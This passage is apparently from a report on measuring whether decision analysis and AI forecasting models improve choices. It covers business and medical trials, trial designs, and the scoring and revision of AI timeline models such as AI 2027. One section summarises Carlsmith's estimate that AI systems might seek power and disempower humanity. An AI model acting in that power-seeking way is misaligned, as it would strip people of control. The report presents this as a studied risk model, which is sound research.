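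The training resembles decision analysis in teaching founders to decide in advance what result would make them stop. A founder who does this treats a market test as the oil company should treat a seismic survey, as information worth paying for only if it could change the choice. But she doesn't have to state probabilities or calculate expected values. The trials therefore support disciplined testing, which is one part of decision analysis, but don't show whether the calculations add value. Founders also control their own companies, so the trials don't reflect the risk that a large organization will ignore a good analysis.

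### AI advice for small businesses

Advice from an AI system is much cheaper to deliver than ten training sessions. Nicholas Otis and colleagues tested such advice in a five-month trial with 640 entrepreneurs in Kenya (*The Uneven Impact of Generative AI on Entrepreneurial Performance*). They randomly assigned some entrepreneurs to receive a GPT-4 business mentor on WhatsApp and the rest to receive a standard business guide.

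Access to the mentor had no detectable effect on average revenue and profit. Entrepreneurs whose businesses were already doing well gained about 15%, while those whose businesses were doing badly did about 8% worse. Both groups asked for advice, but the weaker performers asked about harder problems. If the split is real, the mentor helped some owners and hurt others, and the two effects roughly cancelled out in the average. Researchers who look at several subgroups will sometimes find such a split by chance, so this one needs confirmation in a new sample.

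GPT-4 dates from 2023 and is far weaker than current models, so owners can probably get better advice now than they did in the trial. Better advice might not remove the gap, because owners still have to decide what to ask, which suggestions to follow and how to carry them out. As with the founders, the trial measured the effect on business results without requiring anyone to compare options by expected value.

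### Patients and the choice of a measure

The largest body of trials comes from medicine. A patient decision aid is a booklet, video or program that sets out the options for a treatment or test, gives the chances of benefit and harm, and helps patients work out what matters most to them. It covers most steps of a decision analysis but not the final calculation. In 2024, Dawn Stacey and colleagues reviewed 209 trials of these aids, with more than 107,000 participants, for Cochrane, an organization that compiles medical evidence.

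| Measure | Effect of the aid, compared with usual care |
|---|---|
| Knowledge of the options | About 12 points higher out of 100 |
| Accurate idea of the risks | 1.9 times as likely |
| Choice that matches the patient's values | 1.75 times as likely |

If 40% of patients would make a choice that fits their values without an aid, the last figure implies that 70% would do so with one. An earlier edition of the review also looked at trials that measured patients' health and found that the aids had no apparent effect on it.

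A decision aid can be useful without improving survival. Suppose two cancer treatments give the same chance of survival but have different side effects. An aid that helps every patient choose the side effects they mind less will leave survival unchanged, so a trial that measured only survival would show no benefit. But when the choice is between an effective drug and an ineffective one, the trial should measure health.

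If a company's options differ mainly in profit, then profit, or a careful outside estimate of it, is the right measure. But if the directors are trading profit against safety or independence, a higher profit may only mean that the analysis left out the other things they cared about.

Measures close to the decision can also mislead. Knowledge tests often cover the facts that the aid has just taught, so part of the gain is unsurprising. An aid that asks patients to write down their values may also lead them to state values that fit the treatment they already want. A company would make an extreme version of this mistake if it scored its choices by whether they matched the option with the highest expected value in its own model, because it could get a perfect score by always following a bad model.

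The medical trials give good evidence that an aid can improve what people know and change what they choose. There is less evidence on whether aids help people make choices that match their values, since only 21 of the 209 trials contributed to that estimate. The results may also not apply to organizations, because patients usually choose for themselves, while a manager who learns the true odds may still want to protect a budget.

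### Designs for organizations with few decisions

A comparison of wells could need more than a thousand in each group, and no company makes thousands of comparable decisions a year. But a company can learn something from far fewer decisions if it controls who gets the analysis and measures something more closely tied to the choice than final profit.

A company can measure the effect of a decision method by introducing it to its divisions in random order. At each date, the divisions that already have the method are the treated group and the rest are the control group, so a rise in the oil price affects both. If a company with four divisions trains two of them and those two then do best, this could easily be due to chance, because there are only six ways to pick two divisions from four. If it trains one division at a time, there are 24 possible orders, so a pattern of results that fits the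 actual order better than all the others would arise by chance only about 4% of the time. If a company has eight divisions and trains four at once, there are 70 ways to pick the four.

This design tests all four links, but it assumes that trained divisions don't pass the method on and that managers don't postpone big decisions until their division is trained. It also works badly if the benefits take ten years to appear, because by then every division has the method. A company could get results sooner by checking whether trained divisions drop more projects or make better calibrated forecasts, but this would test fewer of the links.

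Some managers will refuse an analysis whatever headquarters wants. The company can instead offer free analyst time to a random half of its projects and leave each team to decide whether to accept. The researcher compares all the projects with an offer to all those without one, then corrects for the teams that didn't respond to it:

Effect per analysis = (average result with offer − average result without offer) / (share analyzed with offer − share analyzed without offer)

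Suppose that teams analyze 60% of the projects with an offer and 20% of the others, and that projects with an offer are worth $0.8 million more on average. The offer led teams to analyze an extra 40% of projects, so the effect is $0.8 million divided by 0.4, or $2 million per analysis. This avoids the mistake of regrouping teams by what they chose to do, as in the business game. But the offer must not affect results in any other way, for example by convincing a team that headquarters is watching. The $2 million also applies only to teams that analyze because of the offer. Teams that would analyze without an offer, or refuse even with one, might gain more or less. Because the offer changes behavior in only 40% of projects, the study needs about six times as many projects as one in which every team complies.

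The cheapest design is to have managers write down what they would choose, and how sure they are, before they see the analysis. Kodak and others had to reconstruct this initial choice. Comparing it with the final choice shows how often an analysis changes a decision, but someone outside the project has to estimate whether the change is an improvement. Managers may also be reluctant to abandon a choice they have written down, or may give it little thought because they know a full study is coming. The company can check for both distortions by asking only a random half of managers to write anything down.

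Recorded choices also make a randomized trial much more efficient. When the manager and the analysis agree, it makes no difference which one the company follows, so those decisions add only noise. In the earlier example, where analysis changed the choice for only one well in ten, a trial that randomizes every well needs more than 130,000 wells in each group. If the company randomizes only the wells where the two disagree, choosing at random which to follow, it needs about 1,370 in each group. Finding that many disagreements would take roughly 27,000 wells, which is about a tenth of the original total but still too many for one company. The smaller trial would also miss any benefit from an analysis giving a manager the confidence to act on a choice he already favored.

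### Can anyone randomize a merger?

Executives may object that all this suits wells and startups, but that nobody can toss a coin over a merger.

A trial of decision analysis can avoid this objection by randomizing the aid rather than the choice of which company to buy. It can decide at random whether the directors get an independent analysis before they vote, or which of two methods their advisers use. A trial can also randomize the order in which companies get the method. Macmillan had difficulty getting rival companies to accept a trial, and random order makes this easier because every company gets the method after a limited wait.

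Directors might reasonably refuse to vote without seeing a study that is already finished. They have less reason to refuse a trial of something they wouldn't otherwise have bought, such as a second team that looks for alternatives the first one missed. But such a trial measures the value of the addition, not the value of analysis compared with none.

The shortage of large decisions is harder to overcome. Suppose 50 companies pool their results and each makes two major decisions a year. If analysis improves the value of a decision by 0.3 standard deviations, a trial needs about 350 decisions in all. The companies would take three and a half years to make that many, and the results would take more years to become known. If the improvement is 0.1 standard deviations, the trial needs about 3,100 decisions, which would take 31 years to make. An improvement that small could still be worth many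 times the cost of the analysis when each decision involves a billion dollars.

Researchers also cannot simply apply the results of trials on smaller decisions to the largest ones. A merger has fewer precedents than a decision to drill a well, so its probabilities depend more on judgment, and more people have careers at stake. The companies that volunteer for a trial may also be those most willing to listen to an analysis. For the largest choices, a trial can realistically show whether analysis changes what boards do and whether outside experts prefer the new choice. An effect on profits would have to be large to show up within a director's career.

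## Quantitative models of AI's future and the decisions they have informed

A government preparing for AI that can do the work of human experts has no precedent to draw on. Since 2020, researchers have built explicit numerical models that use stated assumptions to estimate dates or probabilities for such AI and its consequences. A decision maker could use these probabilities in a decision analysis, but the models are not complete analyses themselves because they don't compare options.

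### The main models

Ajeya Cotra's biological anchors report (2020) forecasts when developers will be able to train an AI as capable as a person. Cotra made five guesses at how much computation the training would require, based on biological quantities such as the computing capacity of the human brain, and took a weighted average. Her model then projects "effective compute", the amount of computation that developers can afford multiplied by the efficiency of their methods. The median date for effective compute to reach the requirement is in the early 2050s.

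According to AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025), Tom Davidson's takeoff model (2023) sets the requirement in the same way but adds a feedback loop. As AI takes over more research tasks, research speeds up and better AI arrives sooner.

Joe Carlsmith's 2021 report *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* estimates the probability of existential catastrophe by 2070. Carlsmith multiplies the probabilities of six steps, each assuming the ones before it: advanced AI that can plan becomes feasible (65%), people have strong incentives to build it (80%), safe versions are much harder to build (40%), some systems seek power in damaging ways (65%), they disempower humanity (40%), and this is an existential catastrophe (95%). The product is about 5%. If the first five figures were each ten percentage points higher, it would be 12%. Carlsmith later raised his own estimate to more than 10%.

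The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, published the AI 2027 timelines model in April 2025 alongside a detailed scenario of rapid AI progress. The model predicts when a leading company will have a superhuman coder, an AI that can do any coding task the company's best engineer can, but much faster and more cheaply. One version extends the trend in time horizons, which the research group METR measures. A system's time horizon is the length of task it can complete at a given success rate, usually 50%, measured by how long the task takes a skilled human. The other version starts from a benchmark of AI research tasks and adds time for the gap between the benchmark and real work.

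The group replaced this model in December 2025 with the AI Futures Model, which also covers the later path to superintelligence. A METR researcher published a simplified version, according to the organization's *February 2026 progress report* (2026).

A time-horizon forecast needs a starting point, a growth rate and the horizon at which AI reaches the forecast milestone. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) reports horizons of up to 27 hours for public models and a doubling time of about 3.6 months. The table shows how long it would take to reach longer horizons from there, counting 2,000 working hours as a year. In the last column, each doubling takes 10% less time than the one before.

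| Horizon required | Steady doubling | Accelerating doubling |
|---|---|---|
| One month | 9 months | 9 months |
| One year | 22 months | 17 months |
| Three years | 28 months | 20 months |
| Unlimited | Never | 36 months |

The modelers defend acceleration by arguing that an AI better than people at tasks of every length has an unlimited horizon, which steady doubling could never produce. But this argument doesn't establish when the acceleration starts or how strong it is. Assuming acceleration rather than steady doubling makes little difference for a one-month horizon but a large difference for a very long one.

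### What can be scored so far

The main predicted milestones are still in the future, but researchers can already check many of the inputs and intermediate predictions. Astral Codex Ten's *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* checks Cotra's and Davidson's forecasts, drawing on John Crox's 2025 report card and data from the research group Epoch. Both had predicted spending on AI and the price of computation fairly well, but they expected methods to become about 30% more efficient each year, when the actual improvement was about 200%. Overall, they expected effective compute to grow 3.6-fold a year, but it grew 10.7-fold.

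The effect of this error is easy to see if effective compute has to grow by a factor of 10¹², roughly the increase the blog mentions. If it grows by a constant factor of g each year, that takes 12 / log₁₀(g) years.

| Assumption | Growth per year | Years needed |
|---|---|---|
| Original estimates | 3.6× | 21.6 |
| Only the efficiency of methods corrected | 8.3× | 13.1 |
| All growth rates corrected | 10.7× | 11.7 |

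The growth-rate input accounts for most of the difference. When Crox put the measured growth rates into Davidson's model, its median for human-level AI moved from 2043 to 2030. The new median is close to many current forecasts, but that doesn't make it accurate.

AI 2027 made more short-term predictions. In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) scored their own scenario and found that progress on its quantitative measures was about 65% of the predicted pace. In July 2026 they revised this figure to about 75%.

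| Prediction | AI 2027 | Actual |
|---|---|---|
| Best score on SWE-bench Verified, a coding benchmark, by mid-2025 | 85% | 74.5% |
| OpenAI's annualized revenue in 2025 | $18 billion | About $20 billion |
| Leading company valued at $500 billion | June 2025 | October 2025 |

The overall score depends heavily on the weights. Averaging over individual predictions instead of categories gave 75% in the February grading, and the median prediction was 84%. In an exchange on the newsletter Second Thoughts, a critic objected that the 65% score mostly reflected benchmarks and data centers, while AI's effect on the speed of research was only 17% of what was predicted. The AI 2027 team replied that the leading companies' revenue had since exceeded the scenario's figures.

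Measured by time horizon, AI progressed at 1.04 times the pace of a typical run of the April 2025 model, but at only 0.66 times the pace of the curve that the group had published, because that curve contained an error. A reader who planned around the published curve would have expected AI to improve faster than it did.

By late 2026 the forecasts were erring in the other direction, by underestimating the speed of progress. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) examined how much AI was speeding up the company's research. As Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) summarize it in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Anthropic was making progress at about twice its historical rate, and perhaps 80% of the acceleration came from AI. They conclude that AI alone was speeding up progress 1.7-fold (80% of a doubling, on a logarithmic scale, is 2^0.8 ≈ 1.7).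 The speed-up came five months earlier than in the AI 2027 scenario. Less than three months before, even the most aggressive version of their model had put the chance of such a speed-up by November at under 4%.

The measurement is uncertain. METR would not have been surprised by any rate from 1.3 to 3 times the historical one, which would put AI's contribution between 1.2-fold and 2.4-fold by the same calculation. Outsiders can't check the estimate because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative.

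*The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compares forecasts with figures that OpenAI and Google published about their own staff's use of AI. Naam estimates from benchmark scores that the best models in September 2026 should have completed 26.7-hour tasks 80% of the time. The companies' figures imply task lengths of only about 12 minutes at OpenAI and 9 minutes at Google.

Part of this gap may come from the 80% standard. If 15% of the tasks employees hand to an AI are impossible or too vague to complete, the AI has to complete 94% of the rest to reach 80% overall. If more than 20% are, no AI can reach 80% at any task length. Naam responds to this objection and to the suggestion that Anthropic is far ahead. His comparison is still good evidence against treating a benchmark horizon as the length of job a company can hand to an AI.

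The forecasts are also hard to score because the tasks used to measure time horizons keep changing. In January 2026 Cotra predicted that the longest time horizon at the end of the year would be about 24 hours, with a 60% chance of 15 to 40 hours. Cotra (2026) explains in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* that by March a new model had reached about 12 hours and her forecast already seemed much too conservative. METR's November figure of 27 hours is close to her January median, but it comes from new, harder tasks, so it doesn't settle whether she was right in January or in March.

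Two statistical checks suggest that the growth rate of AI time horizons is more reliable than their level. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, allowed for uncertainty in how long the tasks take people. The doubling time changed by less than 10%, but a systematic error in the human times could change the horizons by a factor of 2.3. At a doubling time of 3.6 months, that factor would shift a predicted date by only about four months. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, found that tasks that take people 30 minutes are hardly more difficult for AI than tasks that take people two minutes. Raising the horizon from 3 minutes to 30 was therefore much easier than raising it from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases.

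### One revision and its consequences

In June 2025 a physicist writing under the name titotal published a long critique of the AI 2027 model. The modelers had offered to pay for corrections and gave $500 each to titotal and another critic, Peter Johnson. Their reply, *Response to titotal's critique of our AI 2027 timelines model*, reports the effect of the corrections on the time-horizon version of the model with Lifland's inputs.

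| | Original | Corrected |
|---|---|---|
| Median date for a superhuman coder | August 2027 | November 2029 |
| Chance by the end of 2027 | About 55% | About 30% |

The median moved by 27 months, nine of which came from fixing one bug in the code that calculated how much AI speeds up research.

Suppose a funder could spend $10 million on safety work that would be worth $25 million if a superhuman coder arrived by the end of 2027 and nothing otherwise. If the chance of arrival by then is 55%, the expected net gain is $3.75 million and the funder should pay. If it is 30%, the expected net loss is $2.5 million and the funder should not. The break-even probability is 40%, so the correction changes the decision. If the work would be worth $50 million, the break-even probability would be 20% and the funder should pay in either case. A forecast date can therefore be wrong by years without misleading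 a particular decision maker, but nobody can tell without knowing the decision.

Other revisions moved the median by anything from about a year to 13 years. The milestones differ between rows of the table, so medians can be compared only within a row.

| Year | Milestone | Median before | Median after | Main reason |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | Human-level AI | 2053 | 2043 | Davidson added AI's effect on research |
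| 2025 | Human-level AI | 2043 | 2030 | Crox used measured growth rates |
| April 2026 | Automated coder (Kokotajlo) | Late 2029 | Mid-2028 | Faster progress and a lower requirement |
| November 2026 | Superhuman AI researcher (Kokotajlo) | About the end of 2028 | 2027 | METR's report on Anthropic |

Some of these changes were sensible responses to new data, while others depended on judgment. The date in *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead, 2026) is earlier partly because Kokotajlo cut the time horizon required for an automated coder from three years to one after the model Claude Opus 4.6 impressed him. If time horizons double steadily every four months, that change alone brings the date forward by about six months.

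The model's structure is also uncertain. In *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) acknowledge that they do not know what time horizon, if any finite one, corresponds to automated coding. They therefore added two other ways to set the requirement, one based on how much AI speeds up programmers and the other on AI companies' revenue. Their forecasts barely changed, which was mildly reassuring until METR published its report three months later.

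A result that had less than a 4% chance under a model should reduce confidence in that model. Suppose someone was 90% sure the model was sound, and thought a speed-up this large had a 30% chance if the model was unsound. If METR's central estimate is right, that person should now be about 55% sure the model is sound.

Lifland and colleagues investigated why the model had gone wrong but reached no strong conclusions. They kept using it after discarding all the runs that didn't match METR's estimate of the speed-up. The remaining runs gave a median of February 2027 for a superhuman AI researcher, defined as AI that a company would rather rely on alone than on the best human researchers without AI. If they had started with 10,000 runs, fewer than 400 would have survived, and those may match the speed-up for the wrong reasons. Their simpler extrapolations gave dates from July 2027 to mid-2028,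 but for one of these they also used the surviving runs to judge which inputs were plausible.

### Evidence of influence

A forecast can change a decision maker's beliefs without changing a budget or a rule. The strength of the evidence for a forecast's influence depends partly on whether that evidence comes from the decision maker, the modeler or an outsider's inference.

| Example | Kind of evidence | What it establishes |
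|---|---|---|
| Holden Karnofsky, then co-chief executive of the funder Open Philanthropy, relied on Cotra's report in his 2021 essays on AI timelines | Report by a decision maker | The model informed a funder's beliefs |
| US Vice President JD Vance told the New York Times columnist Ross Douthat in May 2025 that he had read AI 2027 | Report by a decision maker | The scenario reached a senior official |
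| Lifland says he bases his own decisions on such models, with intuitive adjustments | Report by a modeler | The model's builder uses it |
| Cotra, Carlsmith and Davidson all worked for Open Philanthropy when they wrote their reports | Inference | The funder thought the questions worth paying for |

None of these four examples shows that a particular grant, budget or rule would have been different without the model. Open Philanthropy was already funding work on AI risk before Cotra's report, so the report did not necessarily cause the later grants. Karnofsky's essays are the best evidence of the four, because he had authority over the money and explained how the model affected his thinking.

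Timing alone would be weak evidence that a model influenced a decision. If a laboratory doubled its safety budget a month after AI 2027 appeared, its managers might have been reacting to the scenario or to the rapid AI progress that had prompted it.

Lifland and colleagues now urge an industry-wide pause, or at least a much slower pace, because they expect a superhuman AI researcher in 2027. They say METR's report was the largest influence on their new forecast. A government that followed their advice would be relying on METR's measurement at least as much as on a model.

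### Are inaccurate models useful?

Titotal argues that people should not base important decisions on a model without "strong conceptual justifications or empirical validation with existing data". He declined to offer a model of his own because he thought precise yearly forecasts would only make people overconfident. He recommends plans that would work under extreme uncertainty.

The modelers reply that people can't avoid making some forecast. Someone deciding whether to go to law school pays a large cost now for benefits spread over decades, and ignoring AI in that decision means assuming that it won't disrupt legal careers soon. The modelers also think "extreme uncertainty" is too vague to guide a plan. It could mean spreading the probability evenly over the next thousand years, which would justify almost no preparation, or giving even a little weight to the dates that researchers at AI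 companies expect, which would justify a good deal.

This reply shows that probabilities are useful, but not that a detailed model produces better ones than careful judgment. The better argument for the models is that they help people find the source of a disagreement. Cotra said that she had spent the least time on her forecast of progress in methods. The blogger Nostalgebraist pointed out that this forecast rested on a single paper about image classifiers, and the AI researcher Marius Hobbhahn correctly guessed that progress would be faster than she had forecast. They could identify the weak input because Cotra had published it, and they could not have done so if she had only stated that human-level AI would arrive around 2050.

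In *Updates from METR report*, Davidson (2026) divides the feedback loop in AI research into three stages: better AI does more research work, more work increases the total research effort, and more effort produces better AI. This let him consider separately how METR's report affected each stage. The report greatly strengthened his belief in the first stage but changed his mind less about the second, since a shortage of computing power could still slow research later. He therefore expects AI to automate AI research much sooner than he had thought, but is only moderately more confident that progress will then keep accelerating.

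Critics can answer that most people see the date and not the structure. A reader who saw only the scenario's title would have taken 2027 for the central forecast. Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027*, by one of the scenario's authors, explains that Kokotajlo's median had already moved to 2028 before publication and that others on the team had later medians. The team kept 2027 partly because it was still his most likely year and partly because changing it would have been "annoying". The post suggests reading the scenario as a fast case, at about the 80th percentile.

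Cotra's model also shows that publishing the inputs isn't enough. Users could change her inputs, but the published forecast still gave less than a 10% chance to dates as early as the typical median forecast today. Hobbhahn objected that the model used single values for important inputs instead of distributions. A Monte Carlo simulation that drew efficiency growth from a wide range would have given earlier dates more weight and shown how much they depended on that input.

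The defenders' case would be stronger if decision makers who had studied a model changed their plans when an important input changed, but kept them when a correction didn't cross their break-even point. It would support the critics if people who made commitments because of the August 2027 date kept them after the modelers moved it to November 2029, even though they had no other reason to.

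## What evidence would show that AI forecasting models improve strategy and funding

An AI forecast can change a funder's choice between two programs only if it moves the funder's probability estimate past the break-even point, like the 17% chance of oil in the drilling example.

### When a model can change a grant

Suppose a funder can afford only one of two programs. Program A produces results quickly, while program B builds expertise over many years. The value of each depends on whether advanced AI comes soon or late.

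| Program | AI comes soon | AI comes late |
|---|---|---|
| A | 100 | 20 |
| B | 40 | 70 |

If p is the chance of "soon", A is worth 20 + 80p and B is worth 70 − 30p, so A is better only if p is above 50/110, or about 45%.

| Chance of "soon" | Value of A | Value of B |
|---|---|---|
| 30% | 44 | 61 |
| 40% | 52 | 58 |
| 50% | 60 | 55 |

The funder still chooses B if a model raises its estimate from 30% to 40%, but switches to A if the model raises it to 50%. The switch gains 5 if 50% is right and loses 17 if 30% was right.

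Before seeing the model's forecast, the funder doesn't know which way its own probability estimate will move. If it thinks 10% and 50% are equally likely, it expects to choose B (worth 67) at 10% and A (worth 60) at 50%. The average is 63.5, compared with 61 without the model, so the model is worth 2.5. Perfect information would be worth 18 (0.3 × 100 + 0.7 × 70 − 61).

Many choices depend much less on timing, and even a perfect forecast would add little to them. For example, Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, a report for the research organization RAND, recommend investing in innovation whatever the timeline and adjusting workforce policy as changes in the labor market appear.

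They also argue that forecasts can serve as scenarios that help planners develop options. In the example, thinking about both futures might lead the funder to a program C worth 65 if AI comes soon and 60 if it comes late. At a 40% chance that AI comes soon, C is worth 62, which is 4 more than B. The funder's probability hasn't changed, so a study that tracks only probabilities would miss this benefit.

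### A ladder of evidence

The evidence for a model can be of four kinds, listed here from the easiest to collect to the hardest.

| Evidence | Result in the model's favor | Result against it |
|---|---|---|
| Scored forecasts | The model beats simple trend extrapolation on questions written in advance | The trend does as well or better |
| Choices recorded before and after reading the model | Some grants change, in the direction the new probabilities imply | Probabilities move but grants don't, or grants change in no consistent direction |
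| Randomized access across grant decisions | Funders with the model change more grants, and outside judges prefer the new ones | Both groups change equally many, or judges prefer the old ones |
| Later results | More of the grants made with the model turn out well | A study large enough to find a useful gain finds none |

Trend extrapolation is hard to beat. In a 2022 tournament, 169 experts and superforecasters (people with a strong record of prediction) answered 172 questions about threats to humanity. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?* compares their forecasts on the first 38 questions to resolve with two simple rules, one that assumed no change and one that continued the current trend. Individuals did worse than both rules. The median forecast was much better than a typical individual's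 but did not clearly beat the trend rule. The rules did well partly because many questions concerned slow-moving quantities or unlikely events that didn't happen.

These were people's judgments, but a detailed model of AI progress has to pass the same test. If the model's Brier score is better than the trend's by 0.02 on average, and the difference has a standard deviation of 0.15 across questions, an 80% chance of detecting the advantage would require about 440 independent questions.

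The model also has to forecast better than its users can with what they already know. *Designing probabilistic AI monsoon forecasts to inform agricultural decision-making* (Aitken, Masiwal and colleagues, 2026) gives an example from India. In one region, the historical record of starting dates gives a 9% chance that the monsoon will begin in the week after June 26. A farmer who has seen that it has not begun by then should put the chance at 42%. A forecast of 30% would look like a big improvement on the historical figure, but a farmer who trusted it would be worse off. A funder who follows AI news may likewise have information that a model built two years earlier lacks.

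Even accurate forecasts may not improve decisions. *When better traffic forecasts fail to improve signal control* (2026) tested forecasts for traffic lights using data from Xuancheng, China. Better forecasts did not reliably shorten queues. On the real test days, even a controller given the actual upcoming traffic did no better on queues than one given no information about the future.

Burlig, Jina and colleagues (2025), in *Beliefs, forecasts, and investments*, asked farmers in 250 Indian villages when they expected the monsoon, then gave a randomly chosen group of villages a forecast of its arrival about 40 days ahead. Afterward, the expectations of farmers who got the forecast were 26% closer to the actual date than those of the control group.

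The forecast that year was for an average monsoon. Farmers who had expected a late one, which is bad for crops, invested substantially more than similar farmers who didn't get the forecast. Farmers who had expected an average monsoon changed nothing. Those who had expected an early one seem to have invested less, though chance could explain the drop in their overall investment. The increases and decreases would have partly cancelled out in an average across all farmers, but Burlig and colleagues could separate the groups because they had recorded each farmer's expectation beforehand.

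*Identifying Causal Effects in Information Provision Experiments* (2023) describes a similar experiment with companies by Kumar, Gorodnichenko and Coibion. The companies first stated how fast they expected the economy to grow, and some, chosen at random, then received a forecast. The researchers later collected the companies' revised expectations and, after six months, their decisions.

To show that changed decisions are better, a study also has to define "better" in advance. *Underspecified Human Decision Experiments Considered Harmful* (2024) describes a hypothetical experiment on ways of displaying election forecasts. Participants earn a bonus if their candidate wins a simulated election, whether or not they vote. Since voting neither costs nor earns them anything, no display can lead to better voting decisions, even if one makes people respond more strongly to the forecast. A study of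 grants has the same problem if the researchers don't define a good grant beforehand.

### How many grants a trial needs

Suppose half of a funder's grants are good, and a model would raise the share to 60%. By the formula used for the oil wells, each group needs

n = (0.50 × 0.50 + 0.60 × 0.40) × (2.80 / 0.10)² ≈ 385

This assumes that judges label every grant correctly. If they label each grant correctly only 77% of the time, a group in which 60% of grants are good will appear to have 0.6 × 0.77 + 0.4 × 0.23 = 55.4% good ones. The other group will still appear to have 50%. The apparent difference shrinks from 10 points to 5.4, and the number of decisions needed rises to about 1,340 per group.

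The 77% is taken from *TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026), a test of whether AI models can judge proposals for AI safety research. Claude Opus 4.6 wrote 135 proposals. Ten safety researchers scored them from 1 to 5, discussed their disagreements in pairs and revised their scores. The test uses 92 pairs of proposals that one researcher had scored at least two points apart with strong confidence. Researchers who had not discussed the proposals with that person favored the same proposal 77% of the time. The best AI model in the study matched the confident researcher's preference 60% of the time.

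The figure therefore measures agreement among researchers, and only on pairs where one of them saw a clear difference. Nobody checked which proposals would lead to better research, so the researchers could agree and still be wrong. Before the discussions and the filtering, Baig and colleagues found only 53% agreement, barely above the 50% expected by chance. If two judges are equally accurate and err independently, 53% agreement means each is right about 62% of the time. With judges of that accuracy, a trial would need about 6,500 decisions per group.

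Using more judges helps if their mistakes are independent. If three such judges are each right 77% of the time, their majority verdict is right 87% of the time, which cuts the requirement from 1,340 to about 725. Extra judges can correct for a colleague who misreads a proposal, the cause of 17% of the disagreements in *TASTE*, but not for a mistaken belief that they all share.

Even the smallest of these numbers is large for a single funder. The charity evaluator GiveWell made 131 awards in 2025 (Griffin 2026, *GiveWell Hits Record $418M in Grants*). At that rate, if every award entered the trial, GiveWell would need about six years to reach 770 awards and about 20 years to reach the 2,680 required with judges who are right 77% of the time.

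### Everyone gets the same future

Adding more grants to a trial would not help if their results all depend on the same event. Suppose a model is right to raise the probability that AI comes soon from 30% to 50%, and this leads funders with access to it to choose program A while the others choose B. If AI comes soon, the trial will show a gain of 60 for each funder with the model. If AI comes late, it will show a loss of 50. The expected gain is 5, but no trial will show that, however many funders it includes.

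Aitken and colleagues prove the same result for weather. A trial in one season compares farmers who prepared for a flood with farmers who didn't, but either all of them are flooded or none are. Researchers can pool weather data from several years and regions, but they can't do the same for the arrival of advanced AI because it will happen only once.

Aitken and colleagues propose measuring changed decisions instead. If a forecast is calibrated and accounts for what its users already know, users who change their decisions because of it can expect to benefit. But the calibration of AI models is in doubt, so a changed grant decision is evidence of improvement only if the model has also done well on scored forecasts.

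Funders could also judge grants on results that don't depend on the date AI arrives, such as whether other researchers used a project's findings. The trial would then not depend on a single event, but it would leave untested much of what funders consult a timeline model for.

Sarma and colleagues warn that forecasters and AI companies share social networks and incentives, which can lead to correlated errors. If 20 funders all put the chance of "soon" at 50% after reading the same scenario, their agreement counts as one piece of evidence. News of a model also reaches funders in the comparison group, which hides part of its effect, as the secret spreadsheets did in the business game.

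### Forecasts that change what they predict

A forecast can help cause or prevent what it predicts. Sarma and colleagues recount that Gordon Moore's observation about the growth of computing power became a target for the whole chip industry, and that Moore called it "more or less a self-fulfilling prophecy".

A forecast's accuracy is hard to interpret when people's responses to it can change the outcome. Suppose a model gives a 50% chance that advanced AI will come soon, and an alarmed government restricts AI development, which lowers the chance to 20%. If AI then comes late, the model will seem to have overestimated the chance, though it may have been correct and useful. A forecast of an early date can also look accurate because investors believed it and spent enough on chips to bring it about. *When Predictions Shape Reality* (2026) lists misleadingly high performance scores among the risks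 of such feedback.

Modelers can reduce the problem by making their forecasts conditional on the reaction. They could publish a 50% chance of "soon" if no major government restricts AI development and a 20% chance if one does. According to *Joint Scoring Rules* (2024), this removes the forecast's influence on the outcome, because the forecast affects the outcome only through the reaction. But only one of the two conditions will occur, so nobody can score the other forecast. A forecaster who wants the government to act could therefore exaggerate the danger of doing nothing.

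A single funder that reads a model privately has little effect on when AI arrives, so self-fulfilling forecasts are less of a problem for a trial of grant decisions than for a scenario that senior officials read.

### Tests that don't wait for advanced AI

The final verdict on a timeline model may come after the funder has spent its money. Four methods give earlier but weaker evidence.

Modelers can make short-range predictions of quantities that their long-range forecasts depend on, such as AI's effect on the speed of research. A model that gets these wrong is unlikely to get the later dates right except by luck. Accurate short-range predictions are weaker evidence, because a model can predict next year's progress well and still be wrong about the horizon AI needs to automate research. Among the 169 forecasters in the 2022 tournament, short-range accuracy had almost no correlation with views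 on long-term risks, so their record so far doesn't show whose long-term views to trust.

Simulations let researchers test forecasts against many possible futures instead of just one. A researcher could simulate AI progress using rules hidden from participants, show them the first few years of data and ask them to divide a budget between programs like A and B. Because the researcher would know the rules and payoffs, they could run hundreds of different futures and calculate how much a forecast added. The traffic study included a constructed case of this kind, in which information about the future cut costs by 61.5%, showing that the controller could use a good forecast when one mattered. However, the real world may not follow any of the rules the researcher programmed.

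Funders can also replay old decisions using only the information available at the time. *IdeaTaste* (2026) ran a similar test on research ideas. Six AI models read scientific literature up to 2025 and wrote more than 90,000 proposals, which were compared with what scientists published in 2026. The models often chose the right topics but rarely the specific approaches that scientists took. A funder could give reviewers its 2022 applications and a forecast from 2022, then check their choices against what the projects achieved. But reviewers, human or AI, may already know what happened after 2022, and the funder has few results for the projects it rejected.

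Funders could address the shortage of grants by pooling their decisions. Twenty funders that each contribute 40 decisions would have 800, enough for two groups of 385. They would have to agree on what counts as a good grant, and the outcomes of all their grants would still depend on the same future events.

### What funders have tried

In March 2025, as the US government cut foreign aid, GiveWell and Open Philanthropy each paid $72,000 for superforecasters' predictions of future aid budgets (GiveWell, 2025). GiveWell recorded a 20% chance that the forecasts would change at least one of its grant decisions by March 2026. If that were the only benefit, the change would have to be worth about $360,000 to justify GiveWell's share of the cost.

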